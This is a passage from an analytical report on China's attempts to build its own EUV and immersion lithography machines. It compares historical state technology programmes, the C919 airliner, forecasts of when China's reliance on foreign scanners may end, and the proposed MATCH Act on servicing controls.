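The life of the mirror that collects the light also limits production. On ASML's figures for 2015, a mirror would last about four days and take two more to change. If each replacement took three months to make, a single machine would need about 15 being made at any time. On the 2020 figures, it would need about four. These estimates exclude mirrors that technicians can clean and reuse, but they show why a powerful source that quickly ruins its mirror would be of little use to a country short of good mirrors.

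ASML's next light source will fire three laser pulses at each of 100,000 droplets a second, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output 50%* (2026) reports that ASML expects its customers to print about 330 wafers an hour by 2030. A Chinese machine could be useful at a much lower rate. With a reliable 100 watts, it might print 50 wafers an hour, so four or five machines could match the output of one NXE:3800E. A chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML might accept that if someone could supply enough sets of optics.

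### Mirrors and stages

Optics are the main reason the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML's machines, according to Reuters' sources. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics integrated the EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which got the machine working in early 2025, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement. That March the institute was offering lithography researchers with doctorates "uncapped" salaries, so it was evidently short of experts.

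The mirrors must be so smooth that, according to heise, one enlarged to the size of the Earth would have no bump bigger than a toy car. Nobody has published the reflectivity of Changchun's mirrors. If it were 60% instead of the 68% that Mizoguchi gives as usual, about a quarter as much light would reach the wafer after eleven reflections, and a 15-watt source would print as slowly as one of less than 4 watts with the usual mirrors.

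China may not yet have mastered lenses for deep ultraviolet light, which are easier to make than EUV mirrors. The Financial Times' sources said Yuliangsheng's immersion machine used projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but people in the industry said such lenses could turn up on the second-hand market. If the newspaper's sources are right, China's most advanced scanner in factory tests depends on a part its makers cannot reorder. That would also be a bad sign for the EUV mirrors, although a different group may be making those.

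Much less information is public about the stages. The flat-motor stage that Tsinghua developed for immersion scanners is a useful start, because it floats without air bearings, which would leak gas into an EUV machine's vacuum. Its engineers would still have to remove the motors' heat without air to carry it away, and avoid materials whose vapour could contaminate the mirrors. All About Industries suggests that integrating and adjusting the parts of an EUV machine can take months, but ASML's experience suggests years.

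### Reasons to doubt the claims

*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that China's way of funding technology encourages exaggeration. Large sums of state money produce many overlapping projects, some of which survive for political reasons after they have failed technically. Local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's attention, so they have good reason to advertise small advances as breakthroughs.

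Korean specialists made similar criticisms after Langdao Silex showed its source. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, said that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity attracts more money. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought China might also want to persuade the United States that its export controls are pointless. Ahn said that a Korean company could truthfully announce that it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for commercial chip production.

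These arguments apply well to Langdao Silex, a young company with a product to promote, but less well to the Shenzhen prototype, which China tried to keep secret. CSIS was writing before Reuters revealed the prototype, and mainly about an electron-beam machine from Hangzhou. Managers of a secret project can still mislead their superiors, and outsiders have less chance to correct them. The gap between the official target of 2028 and the insiders' date of 2030 suggests that the official target is already somewhat optimistic.

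Several teams are working on EUV light sources, which can fairly be criticised as duplication. It would be more harmful if SMEE, SiCarrier and the Shenzhen team were each trying to build a complete EUV machine, because the result could be several half-finished scanners. This may be happening, since accounts conflict about who is integrating what.

China's foreign competitors are sceptical too. Fouquet said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV left China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chipmaking, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！ASML CEO富凯：还要追赶10至15年* (2026). He said the barriers included long-term stable operation as well as the optics, light source and precise control. Rahmoune's *Machine EUV : la Chine aurait encore 15 ans de retard* (2026) reports that a manager at Zeiss estimated the gap in EUV at about 15 years. Both men know the technology well, but Fouquet also wants permission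 to keep selling older machines to China, and a large gap makes those sales look safer.

### What China has that ASML lacked

ASML spent years on ideas that did not work, such as using xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin. The AI Futures Project points out that China can skip such steps. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was "just a question of timeline" because commercial EUV already exists. Knowing what worked saves the most time on design choices like the fuel, and less on reliability, because each fault depends on the particular parts in the machine.

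Money is unlikely to be the main constraint. In 2024 China launched the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan ($48 billion), and lithography is one of its priorities. CSIS mentions a plan to invest $43 billion in EUV development, though some of this may be the same money. Either sum is several times what Intel, Samsung and TSMC together invested in ASML in 2012. But China's suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf had when they started on EUV, and many grew out of university projects instead of commercial businesses. Chinese companies have also barely begun work on the resists that EUV needs.

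American chipmakers stayed with Nikon while Sematech was supporting GCA, but Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines from a foreign supplier. One Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei that chipmakers "have no choice" but to keep giving domestic machines a chance. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have kept testing domestic equipment even though it ruined many of their chips. The AI Futures Project thinks demand for AI chips could eventually lead Chinese companies to want more than 100 EUV machines a year.

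Chinese chipmakers could instead get more out of deep ultraviolet machines. Huawei is redesigning its chips to shorten their internal wiring, and expects this to give the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, even without commercial EUV. If that works, chipmakers will have less reason to accept a poor EUV machine before a good one is ready. Huawei would then be coordinating the EUV programme while reducing its own need for an early machine.

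## What separates the cases that worked from those that failed

Nearly all the programmes described so far built a working machine, but far fewer produced one that customers could rely on or left behind a company that kept making better ones. The table compares these outcomes with the conditions that might explain them. Soviet computing, Europe's rockets, Europe's airliners and EUV lithography each included programmes that had different outcomes, so the eight cases take up 13 rows. A lasting maker here means one that was still selling new generations of machine ten years after its first, without a government assigning it customers.

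| Programme | Main source of money | Design authority | Committed buyer | Machine to copy | Foreign parts | Working prototype | Reliable product | Lasting maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLSI project (Nikon's stepper) | State, chipmakers, Nikon | Nikon | NEC, Toshiba | None at first | Available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sematech (GCA and SVG) | State, chipmakers, owners | Each maker for its own machine | None after trials | Rivals' steppers | Available | Yes | Unproven at scale | No |
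| Soviet ES mainframes | State | Weak council | Assigned users | IBM System/360 | Restricted | Yes | In part | No |
| Soviet Elbrus | State | Moscow institute | Armed forces | None | Restricted | Yes | In part | No |
| Europa | Member governments | Nobody | None | Blue Streak, for one stage | Available | No | No | No |
| Ariane | Mostly France | CNES | France, later Intelsat | None | Available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
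| Concorde | Britain, France | Two companies | British Airways, Air France | None | Available | Yes | Yes | No |
| Airbus | European governments | Toulouse headquarters | Eastern Airlines | Existing airliners | Available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV LLC | Chipmakers | Sandia | None | None | Available | Yes | No | No |
| ASML's EUV machine | Mostly ASML and its customers | ASML | Intel, Samsung, TSMC | American prototype | Available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
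| EUVA | State, companies | Split between Nikon and Canon | Intel, weakly | None | Shut out of American licences | Yes | No | No |
| China's immersion scanner | State | Aishengna, untested | SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT | ASML's scanners | Restricted | Yes | Not yet shown | Too early |
| China's EUV machine | State | Huawei, untested | None yet | ASML's machines | Restricted | Light but no chips | No | Too early |

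Of the 11 cases outside China, ten built a working machine, five clearly produced a reliable product, and four left behind a manufacturer that lasted. A working prototype is therefore weak evidence that a lasting manufacturer will follow.

### Authority and buyers

In all four cases that left a lasting manufacturer, one organisation was in charge of the design. The ES programme, Europa, Concorde and EUVA divided that authority or lacked it, and none left a lasting manufacturer. Concorde still carried passengers for 27 years, so partners who share authority can build a reliable machine if their governments will pay for the duplication.

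GCA, SVG, the Elbrus institute and Sandia each controlled their own designs, but none produced a lasting manufacturer either. Control over the design therefore isn't sufficient, though it looks necessary. Some of that control may also result from success. ASML could settle its disputes with Cymer by buying the company, which a poorer integrator could not have done.

The important difference may be whether customers could refuse the product. The four lasting makers had committed buyers, but NEC and Toshiba could have bought from GCA, and Eastern Airlines from an American manufacturer. The Soviet programmes and Concorde had guaranteed customers too, but Soviet users had to take the computers they were given, and Concorde's only buyers were the national airlines of the two countries that had paid for it. Europa and EUV LLC had no committed buyers, and GCA lost most of its customers once Sematech's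 trial ended.

This explanation is partly circular, because the Soviet makers appear in the table as failures for losing their customers once imports were available. Good machines also attract buyers, so cause and effect can run the other way. Eastern bought the A300 four years after it entered service, and Intelsat chose Ariane after it had reached orbit. Nikon is better evidence, because its future customers paid for the prototype before anyone knew whether it would work.

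### Targets, parts and rival teams

Having a fixed target, rather than having to catch rivals that kept improving, does not predict success. Europa's target was fixed because the speed a rocket needs to reach orbit never changes, and Concorde's was fixed because its designers set their own speed. Yet Europa failed and Concorde found almost no buyers. Nikon and ASML succeeded even though they had to beat competitors who brought out better machines every few years.

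Copying is less valuable when the technology keeps advancing. The ES designers had an excellent machine to copy, but their computers still appeared years after IBM's. Such a delay hurts a maker much less if its customers cannot buy the newer machine.

Access to foreign components fits the results better. All four lasting makers could buy parts abroad, and Airbus used American engines. But the only two finished programmes with severely restricted access were Soviet, so their results could reflect export controls, Soviet planning or both. East Germany's ES-1040 suggests that Western parts helped, although Soviet rocket designers succeeded without open access to them. Several programmes with open access also failed. Buying a difficult part lets an integrator concentrate on the rest of the machine, but the integrator still needs authority and customers.

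Competition between teams seems to help most when they are developing a component and someone can choose between the results. ASML could compare light sources from Cymer and Xtreme in its own scanners. Rival builders of whole machines also compete for customers, which is a problem when customers are few. Sematech split a modest budget between GCA and SVG, and neither got enough orders. Nikon and Canon both built EUV machines under EUVA, then gave up. They had both prospered in the 1980s, when the market for steppers was large enough for two companies.

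### Persistence, and when to stop

Persistence alone does not explain which programmes succeeded. Airbus took 20 years to make an operating profit, and 13 years passed between ASML's first EUV prototypes and the first products on sale. But crediting persistence partly restates the outcome, because a cancelled programme has by definition not persisted. Long-running programmes can also fall short. The Elbrus programme ran for more than 20 years, and the Planar works in Minsk still makes lithography equipment more than 30 years behind the leaders.

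American experience suggests that governments often persist with the wrong projects. In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991) studied six federal programmes: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, photovoltaics (solar cells) and synthetic fuels. The economist Linda Cohen told Michaud in an interview (*LINDA R. COHEN, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*) that only the satellites had clearly repaid the investment. She considered photovoltaics a technical success, although the industry was still small at the time, and called the other four failures.

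Cohen called the four programmes failures because the government did not change them when the technology probably would not work. Losing money was not enough to make them failures, since a government can reasonably pay to find out whether a technology works. The clearest example is the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, which was meant to demonstrate that a reactor could make more nuclear fuel than it used. The case for it assumed fast-growing demand for electricity, scarce uranium and a booming nuclear industry. By 1975 all three assumptions had proved wrong, but the government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years. As its cost rose, managers cut the research that might have led to a better one.

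The book's explanation is political. Clinch River had subcontractors all over the country, so many members of Congress had a reason to protect it. Cohen told Michaud that scientists also learn to propose big projects, because small ones are easier to cancel. Governments can also make the opposite mistake. When oil prices fell, politicians lost interest in alternative energy and its funding collapsed.

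A reply in The American Prospect used the book's data on votes in Congress to argue that local spending matters less than this suggests. Small amounts of spending in a district did not sway its member's vote, and ideology and party mattered more on large, visible projects. This weakens the claim that local spending explains the votes, but it does not explain why Clinch River survived so long. ELDO kept its French stage for similar reasons, although it had no congressional districts.

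Handing the decisions to industry avoids some of this. *Privatizing Public Research* (Cohen and Noll, 1995) describes Sematech as an extreme case of the government delegating management to the companies it subsidises. Cohen and Noll estimated that the US government spent at least $3 billion on private research consortia in the 1994 financial year, and they were pessimistic about the results. They expected some projects to fail and others to provoke opposition if they succeeded, because a subsidy that helps one company can hurt its competitors. Political interference also returned quickly. In one programme meant to award money competitively, Congress reserved more than a quarter of the 1994 budget for particular projects.

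The makers that lasted kept working on the same machine but were willing to change its parts. Airbus dropped the Rolls-Royce engine, and ASML dropped xenon and the synchrotron. A maker needs authority over the design to make such changes, so it is hard to treat persistence and authority as separate causes.

### How much eleven programmes can prove

The combination that fits best is design authority together with a committed buyer. Nikon, Ariane, Airbus, ASML and the Elbrus had both, and four of those five left lasting makers. None of the other six programmes did. If the combination had nothing to do with success, the probability that all four lasting makers would fall among those five is

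(number of ways to choose 4 of 5) / (number of ways to choose 4 of 11) = 5 / 330 ≈ 1.5%

This result is weaker evidence because it came from a search through 21 possible patterns, made up of the six explanations and their 15 pairs. If each pattern had a 1.5% chance of fitting this well by luck, the chance that at least one would do so could be as high as 21 × 1.5%, or about 32%. The result also depends on judgements about individual programmes. For example, counting Sematech as a committed buyer because it trialled 14 GCA steppers would raise the 1.5% to 4.5%.

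The programmes are not independent either. Ariane inherited engineers and a launch base from Europa, and Nikon took part in both the VLSI project and EUVA. Several causes often changed together, as they did between Europa and Ariane. Fame also affects which cases get detailed histories. People write books about Concorde and Airbus, but a consortium that built an adequate machine and disbanded may leave little more than a final report. The six programmes that Cohen and colleagues studied were also large and well known, so they do not correct for this bias towards famous cases.

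### China's C919 as a check

The C919, a single-aisle airliner, offers a modest test of this pattern because it was not one of the cases used to form it. The Chinese state created and owns the aircraft's manufacturer, COMAC, which is the integrator, and China's three largest state-owned airlines are committed buyers. If the pattern holds, the C919 should be reliable and COMAC should last.

The Taipei Times (2021) reported that the programme had already been running for 13 years, one of the longest development periods in aviation. COMAC delivered the first aircraft on 9 December 2022, and it began carrying passengers on 28 May 2023. Chinese companies make most of the airframe, but the engines and avionics (flight electronics) are foreign. Newsday (2025) cites a Bank of America count of 48 major suppliers from the United States, 26 from Europe and 14 from China. Like Airbus with the A300, COMAC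 bought foreign engines and concentrated on the rest of the aircraft.

The C919's integration seems to have worked. Global Times' *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level* (2026) reports that each C919 averaged 3.2 flights a day in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 3.7 for the A320. The Global Times is a state newspaper, and flights per day also depend on the routes an airline chooses, but airlines could not keep up such a schedule with an aircraft that often broke down.

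Production has gone much worse. The 2024 figure below comes from Newsday. The 2026 total comes from the Global Times, whose count of 43 aircraft by the end of September implies four in the first two years. The South China Morning Post (2026) gives the original 2025 target and the 2026 target. *C919 Deliveries Fall Short Despite Reported Cuts To Production Target* (Chen) reports that COMAC cut the 2025 target to 25, while Newsday gives 30.

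| Year | Target | Delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022–2023 | | 4 |
| 2024 | | 13 |
| 2025 | 75, later 25 or 30 | 15 |
| 2026, to September | About 28 for the full year | 11 |

COMAC has averaged about 11 aircraft a year since the first delivery, almost exactly the rate of the A300 in its first five years. But Airbus had too few customers, while COMAC claimed more than 1,200 orders by 2023. Many of those orders may not be firm, since in 2021 COMAC had 815 provisional orders and only five firm ones. In 2023 COMAC expected to make 150 aircraft a year by 2028, according to Fortune (2023).

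The foreign engines left COMAC exposed to trade disputes. Around the end of May 2025, the United States suspended export licences for the C919's LEAP-1C engine, which GE Aerospace makes with the French company Safran. ch-aviation describes this as retaliation for Chinese limits on rare-earth exports. GE confirmed on 7 July that deliveries had resumed (Bruno, *GE Confirms Engines Again Delivered To China*). Dan Taylor of the aviation consultancy IBA told Newsday that the suspension had disrupted COMAC's production plans.

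The suspension lasted about six weeks, so it cannot be the only reason COMAC missed its original target for 2025 by 80%. Max Zenglein, an economist at the Conference Board, a research organisation, told Newsday that COMAC's caution about quality and safety may also have slowed production. Engines are available again, but COMAC has delivered aircraft in 2026 at about the same rate as in 2025, which suggests that it has trouble making them quickly even without US restrictions.

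However, the restrictions did not end completely in July 2025. In October 2026, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department was limiting how many parts suppliers could ship to COMAC, to stop it from stockpiling them (*Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China in trade negotiations*, Jerusalem Post). CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* links a 35% fall in the company's deliveries that year, apparently across all its models, to poor access to Western engines and avionics.

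COMAC cannot yet replace the engine. A Chinese alternative, the CJ-1000A, was due to enter service in 2020, but analysts now expect it between 2028 and 2030 at the earliest (airliners.de, *Auf Luftfahrtschau in Zhuhai wird Neues zum C919-Triebwerk erwartet*, 2026). Once it is ready, COMAC will still have to integrate it with the aircraft. A new engine can change an aircraft's weight, vibration and controls, and regulators will want the combination tested.

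The C919 supports the pattern up to the point of producing a reliable aircraft, but it is too soon to say whether COMAC will last without assigned customers. The three airlines can buy from Airbus, which planned to open its second Chinese assembly line for A320s in 2026, but the state owns the airlines and may not let them refuse the C919. The case also shows a weakness in the comparison. Airbus and COMAC would get the same entry in the table because both had access to foreign parts when they designed their aircraft, but only COMAC later found that another government could interrupt the supply. A state can apparently create an integrator more easily if it lets the integrator buy the hardest parts, but the integrator then has little power over its most important suppliers.

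### Why the atomic bomb and the Moon landing are poor guides

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme both had to integrate very complex systems, but they are weak models for technology that has to succeed commercially, as Stine (2009) explains in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for the US Congress. They are the usual examples of what a determined government can do, and Reuters used the comparison for China's EUV programme.

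Each had a single clear goal, and the government that paid for the work was also the customer. Energy research, by contrast, had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and private companies had to want the results. A lithography machine has the same difficulty, because its buyer wants low cost, high throughput, small overlay errors and little downtime, and improving one can make another worse.

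A government customer can also ignore cost. The Manhattan Project had spent $2.2 billion by 1946, about 15 times its first estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Apollo cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $16 billion for each of its six landings. The government considered the results worth the money, but a chipmaker has to recover the price of a scanner from the chips the machine prints over years of nearly continuous use.

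The Manhattan Project and Apollo also had a natural end. The first closed in 1946 and the last Moon landing was in 1972, and Stine notes that funding for both fell as rapidly as it had risen. Sandia's team reached a similar end point with its EUV prototype in 2001, and its members then moved on to other work. A company that has delivered its first scanner, however, still has to supply spare parts, repair the machine and design the next one.

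The analogy is more useful for the stage before a product exists. Each project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, which shows how much a government can spend when it thinks a threat is serious. The Manhattan Project developed both uranium and plutonium because nobody knew which fuel its engineers could produce in time. For the same reason, China can justify paying for several EUV light sources at first.

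The comparison is also more favourable if the state becomes the customer. A government that needed a limited number of advanced chips for weapons or AI might accept a slow, expensive and unreliable machine, as long as it eventually printed enough chips.

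## How long the lithography chokepoint may last

Forecasts of when China will make advanced chips with its own lithography machines run from about 2030 to the 2040s. Much of the disagreement is about which milestone counts as success, because a programme passes several before its machines noticeably increase a country's computing power.

### Milestones that forecasts confuse

A machine reaches first light when its source works and light passes through the optics. A first working chip shows that the whole machine can stay accurate long enough to print every layer once. First delivery hands the machine to engineers who did not build it. Reliable use means a chipmaker runs it day and night to make chips for sale. The last milestone is having enough machines to print a large share of a country's advanced chips.

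The gaps between these milestones can be long. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes 13 years before chipmakers sold products made with the technology. China's EUV prototype has produced light but no chips, while its immersion scanners are at or near first delivery. A foreign supplier loses its hold one production line at a time, and only as a country reaches the last two milestones.

### The June 2026 forecast

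In June 2026 the AI Futures Project and another blog, The Substrate, jointly forecast when two kinds of Chinese machine would reach large-scale commercial use: immersion machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, and EUV machines that can make chips of 5 nanometres or better. They used ASML's history as a base rate, starting from how long its comparable effort took before considering what is special about China.

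One way they applied that history was to measure how long the whole industry needed. Nikon delivered the first research machine using deep ultraviolet light in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production 30 years later. SMEE started in 2002, so the same interval would end in 2032. An alternative estimate counts from first sales. ASML sold its first such machine 27 years before TSMC's 7-nanometre chips, and SMEE sold its first in 2011, which gives 2038. For EUV, 23 years passed between the founding of EUV LLC and TSMC's first 5-nanometre production. The forecasters added this to 2015, when a national plan made EUV a goal, and to 2021, when Huawei took a central role, which gives 2038 and 2044.

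They also compared Chinese machines with older ASML ones, and judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML introduced a scanner capable of 7-nanometre work eight years after 2007, and TSMC used immersion lithography for 7-nanometre production three years after that. They likened the Chinese EUV prototype to ASML's prototype of 2006 or 2008, 14 or 12 years before 5-nanometre production.

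| Method | Immersion, 7 nm | EUV, 5 nm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time the whole industry took | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Matching machines to ASML's | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

They used these ranges to set anchor dates of the mid-2030s for immersion and the late 2030s for EUV. They added that predicting either milestone in the 2020s would need a strong justification.

The ranges are too narrow, because they all rest on one company's history and on debatable starting points. For example, ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 14 years before TSMC's 7-nanometre production. If China's equivalent is a machine delivered in 2026, the same interval ends in 2040. The dates may also be too late, because Chinese chipmakers want a 7-nanometre scanner now, whereas TSMC had no use for one in 2010. TSMC's other equipment and its customers' designs were not ready then, so some of those years reflect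 the industry's schedule rather than the difficulty of building the machine.

The forecasters list several reasons why China might move faster. It can avoid ASML's dead ends, hire former ASML staff and buy foreign parts, as the EUV project has done. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times. Experienced hires have helped China catch up before. After leaving TSMC and Samsung, Liang Mong Song and the engineers who came with him turned SMIC into a serious competitor.

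The forecasters expect delay mostly because of problems inside the chip factory. When a wafer comes out badly, engineers have to work out whether the scanner or some other step caused the fault, and Chinese chipmakers have less experience of this than ASML's partners had. TSMC had revenue of $122 billion in 2025, while SMIC had $8 billion in 2024. Export controls on machines for etching, coating and measuring wafers also make it harder to set up a production line for testing an advanced scanner. The forecasters did not estimate how many years these problems would add, so their dates are starting points that readers have to adjust themselves.

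### What the start of production changed

A month later, news broke that Aishengna was producing immersion scanners, and ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day. The June forecast concerned large-scale use for 7-nanometre chips, whereas Aishengna planned about five machines in 2026, designed for 28-nanometre chips. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* was therefore wrong to treat the news as an embarrassment for the forecast. James made the opposite mistake in a headline that gave 2038, the latest date in the forecast's range for large-scale use, as the date of the "first viable" Chinese scanner capable of 7 nanometres.

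The news does refute the claim that China could not start producing an immersion scanner this decade. It also justifies a small change to the forecast. The forecasters already knew that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine and that mass production was planned for 2027. They expected the 2027 machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which they date to 2009. If Aishengna's machines reached that standard in 2026, matching them to ASML's history gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before.

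Production may also be growing faster than the July reports suggested. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng was to make 12 machines by the end of the year. This may be the same programme under another name, since Aishengna took in Yuliangsheng's team. SMIC had bought some of Yuliangsheng's machines and was trying them on relatively simple chips, but still relied on ASML's for production.

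### Other forecasts of 2026

| Forecaster | Immersion | EUV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dylan Patel, March | Entirely Chinese machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
| Ahn Jin-ho, April | | High-volume machine unlikely within ten years |
| AI Futures Project, June | Large-scale 7 nm use in the mid-2030s | Large-scale 5 nm use in the late 2030s |
| UBS, reported in September | High-volume production in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |

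Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, sounds much more optimistic about China than the others. But the AI Futures Project points out that ASML's EUV machines could be called pre-commercial for 13 years, so Patel's 2030 and the June forecast's late 2030s could both be right if the two dates refer to different stages of development. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) reports that Ahn, the Hanyang University professor who doubted the publicity around Chinese light sources, told the Korean press that a single demonstration was possible.

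The bank UBS seems to contradict the June forecast on immersion. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the bank's analysts placed China about where ASML was in 2004. They based this partly on a surge in Chinese patents, especially for light sources, though patents are weak evidence that a whole machine works. If China progressed from there at ASML's speed, it would reach 7-nanometre production around 2040. UBS evidently expects faster progress than ASML's or is considering less advanced chips. A factory could be producing many immersion scanners by 2031 while chipmakers still used them only for 28-nanometre chips.

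The Chinese executives who appealed for a national effort in February suggested aiming to begin trial operation of a 7-nanometre line with only Chinese equipment during the five-year plan that ends in 2030. A trial line in 2030 would be consistent with large-scale use a few years later, towards the early end of the June range. None of the four forecasters in the table expects China to mass-produce chips with its own EUV machines this decade.

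### What twenty scanners could print

The number of machines is a poor guide to how many chips they can make. A factory's monthly output, if its immersion scanners are the bottleneck, is

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × 730 × uptime / exposures per wafer

where 730 is the number of hours in an average month. Suppose a chipmaker has 20 scanners, the number Aishengna plans to make in 2027, and each finished wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. With well-integrated machines that print 150 wafers an hour and are fit to run 70% of the time, the output is

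20 × 150 × 730 × 0.70 / 40 ≈ 38,000 wafers a month

With machines that print 50 an hour and are fit to run 40% of the time, it is

20 × 50 × 730 × 0.40 / 40 = 7,300 wafers a month

The speeds, uptimes and number of exposures are assumptions, because nobody has published them for the Chinese machines. The uptimes are plausible compared with those Zhu reported for the dry-scanner project. Forty exposures may be too few for a 7-nanometre chip. With 60, both factories' output would fall by a third, but one would still make about five times as much as the other.

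If the machines' parts are equally good, integration alone accounts for that difference. The worse factory would need 105 scanners to match the better one, which is more than five years of production at 20 a year. Reliable evidence that uptime had risen from 40% to 70% and speed from 50 wafers an hour to 150 would therefore be more significant than an announcement that China had doubled its output of scanners.

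### Advanced chips without EUV

The most advanced chips SMIC has in production are 7-nanometre. It prints them with ASML's immersion machines, exposing the finest layers several times. It has tried to make 5-nanometre chips this way, but too few chips on each wafer work, according to the AI Futures Project. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and has since reached 2 nanometres.

Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association called EUV "effectively indispensable" below 7 nanometres, according to Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade*. Some Chinese companies are more hopeful. TrendForce relays a claim that Nanjing GIAI Optoelectronics cut the variation in line width across a wafer from 2.1 nanometres to 0.8, which might raise yields by 5 to 8% and help Chinese chipmakers produce 3-nanometre chips without EUV. More even lines would help,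 but repeated exposures must also line up with earlier ones, and the claim does not cover alignment.

Extra exposures are especially costly for AI chips, which are often very large. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The table compares a chip of 1 square centimetre, roughly the size of a phone processor, with one of 8 square centimetres, nearly the largest a scanner can print in one field. The defect rates are illustrative.

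| Defects per cm² | Yield of the 1 cm² chip | Yield of the 8 cm² chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 9% |

Tripling the defects cuts the phone chipmaker's output by less than a fifth but the AI chipmaker's by four-fifths. The real loss would be smaller because designers can include spare circuits or join several small chips in one package, but both remedies take space or make the product harder to assemble.

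A government can accept very poor economics for chips it considers vital, and the scanners would add little to the price. Bloomberg puts the cost of an ASML immersion machine at nearly $90 million. If Chinese machines cost the same, 20 of them would cost $1.8 billion, or $30 million a month over five years. If a wafer holds 60 of the large chips, and the worse scanners also cause the higher defect rate, the scanners would cost about $30 per working chip in the better factory and $750 in the worse one. A buyer who could not get advanced AI chips elsewhere would pay the difference.

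The two factories would differ much more in output, with the better one making about a million working chips a month and the worse one about 40,000. State money can cover the higher cost of each chip, but the country would still have few chips until it built many more machines or improved the ones it had. These figures also assume that the supply of memory and packaging keeps up.

### The machines China already has

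For the next few years, most of China's advanced production will depend on scanners it has already bought from ASML. China imported about 180 deep ultraviolet machines from 2021 to 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count, and under Dutch controls it can still get one immersion model capable of 7-nanometre work. These machines need constant maintenance and new parts. American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

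Members of Congress want to close this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced in April, would ban sales of the most important chipmaking machines to any factory in China, except existing factories owned by companies from countries such as South Korea. It would also require licences to service equipment in the most sensitive factories and set a policy of refusing them. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, with one possible 90-day extension. After that, the United States would impose the rules itself on foreign machines that use American technology.

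The MATCH Act's sales ban would cover at least immersion lithography, according to a summary from Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that a House amendment dropped a similar ban on one kind of etching machine but kept the one on lithography.

The proposal had not become law by early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill after softening the part on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. A few days later, Senator Ruben Gallego said the proposal still needed changes and might have to wait until the following year, according to *U.S. law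 affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Dutch government had called the American claim over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. The government also sent its trade minister to Washington to argue against the claim.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that a servicing ban could make the machines Huawei depends on obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the machines might stop working within one year, but gives good reasons for doubt. Most of the people who maintain them in China are Chinese and would probably stay and work for the chipmakers at higher pay. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts, and RSLaser might replace some of the lasers. Other parts would be much harder to find, so a gradual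 decline seems more likely than a sudden stop.

Even a gradual decline in the uptime of imported machines could outweigh China's new production. If all 180 imported machines fell from 90% uptime to 60%, China would lose the equivalent of 54 machines running continuously. Twenty Chinese machines that worked 40% of the time at a third of the speed would replace fewer than three of them. This calculation is simplified, since it assumes that all the imported machines are still running and do similar work. But it suggests that servicing them matters more than Aishengna's output until at least the end of the decade.

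The bill's sponsors have also had to define when a chokepoint ends. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) describes chokepoint equipment as machines that adversaries "cannot produce indigenously", which may have stopped being true of immersion scanners in July. The Senate text sets a much stricter test of whether a Chinese machine is as good as the market leader's. Advanced chipmakers outside countries such as China must be equally willing to use it in high-volume manufacturing, considering its cost, throughput, reliability and precision. China could escape the chokepoint well before its machines passed that test, because its own chipmakers would use a scanner that TSMC would not buy.

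### Whether export controls create the missing buyer

Export controls cut off foreign suppliers, which may give Chinese machine makers the committed buyers that GCA lacked. If so, the controls could shorten the chokepoint they are meant to preserve.

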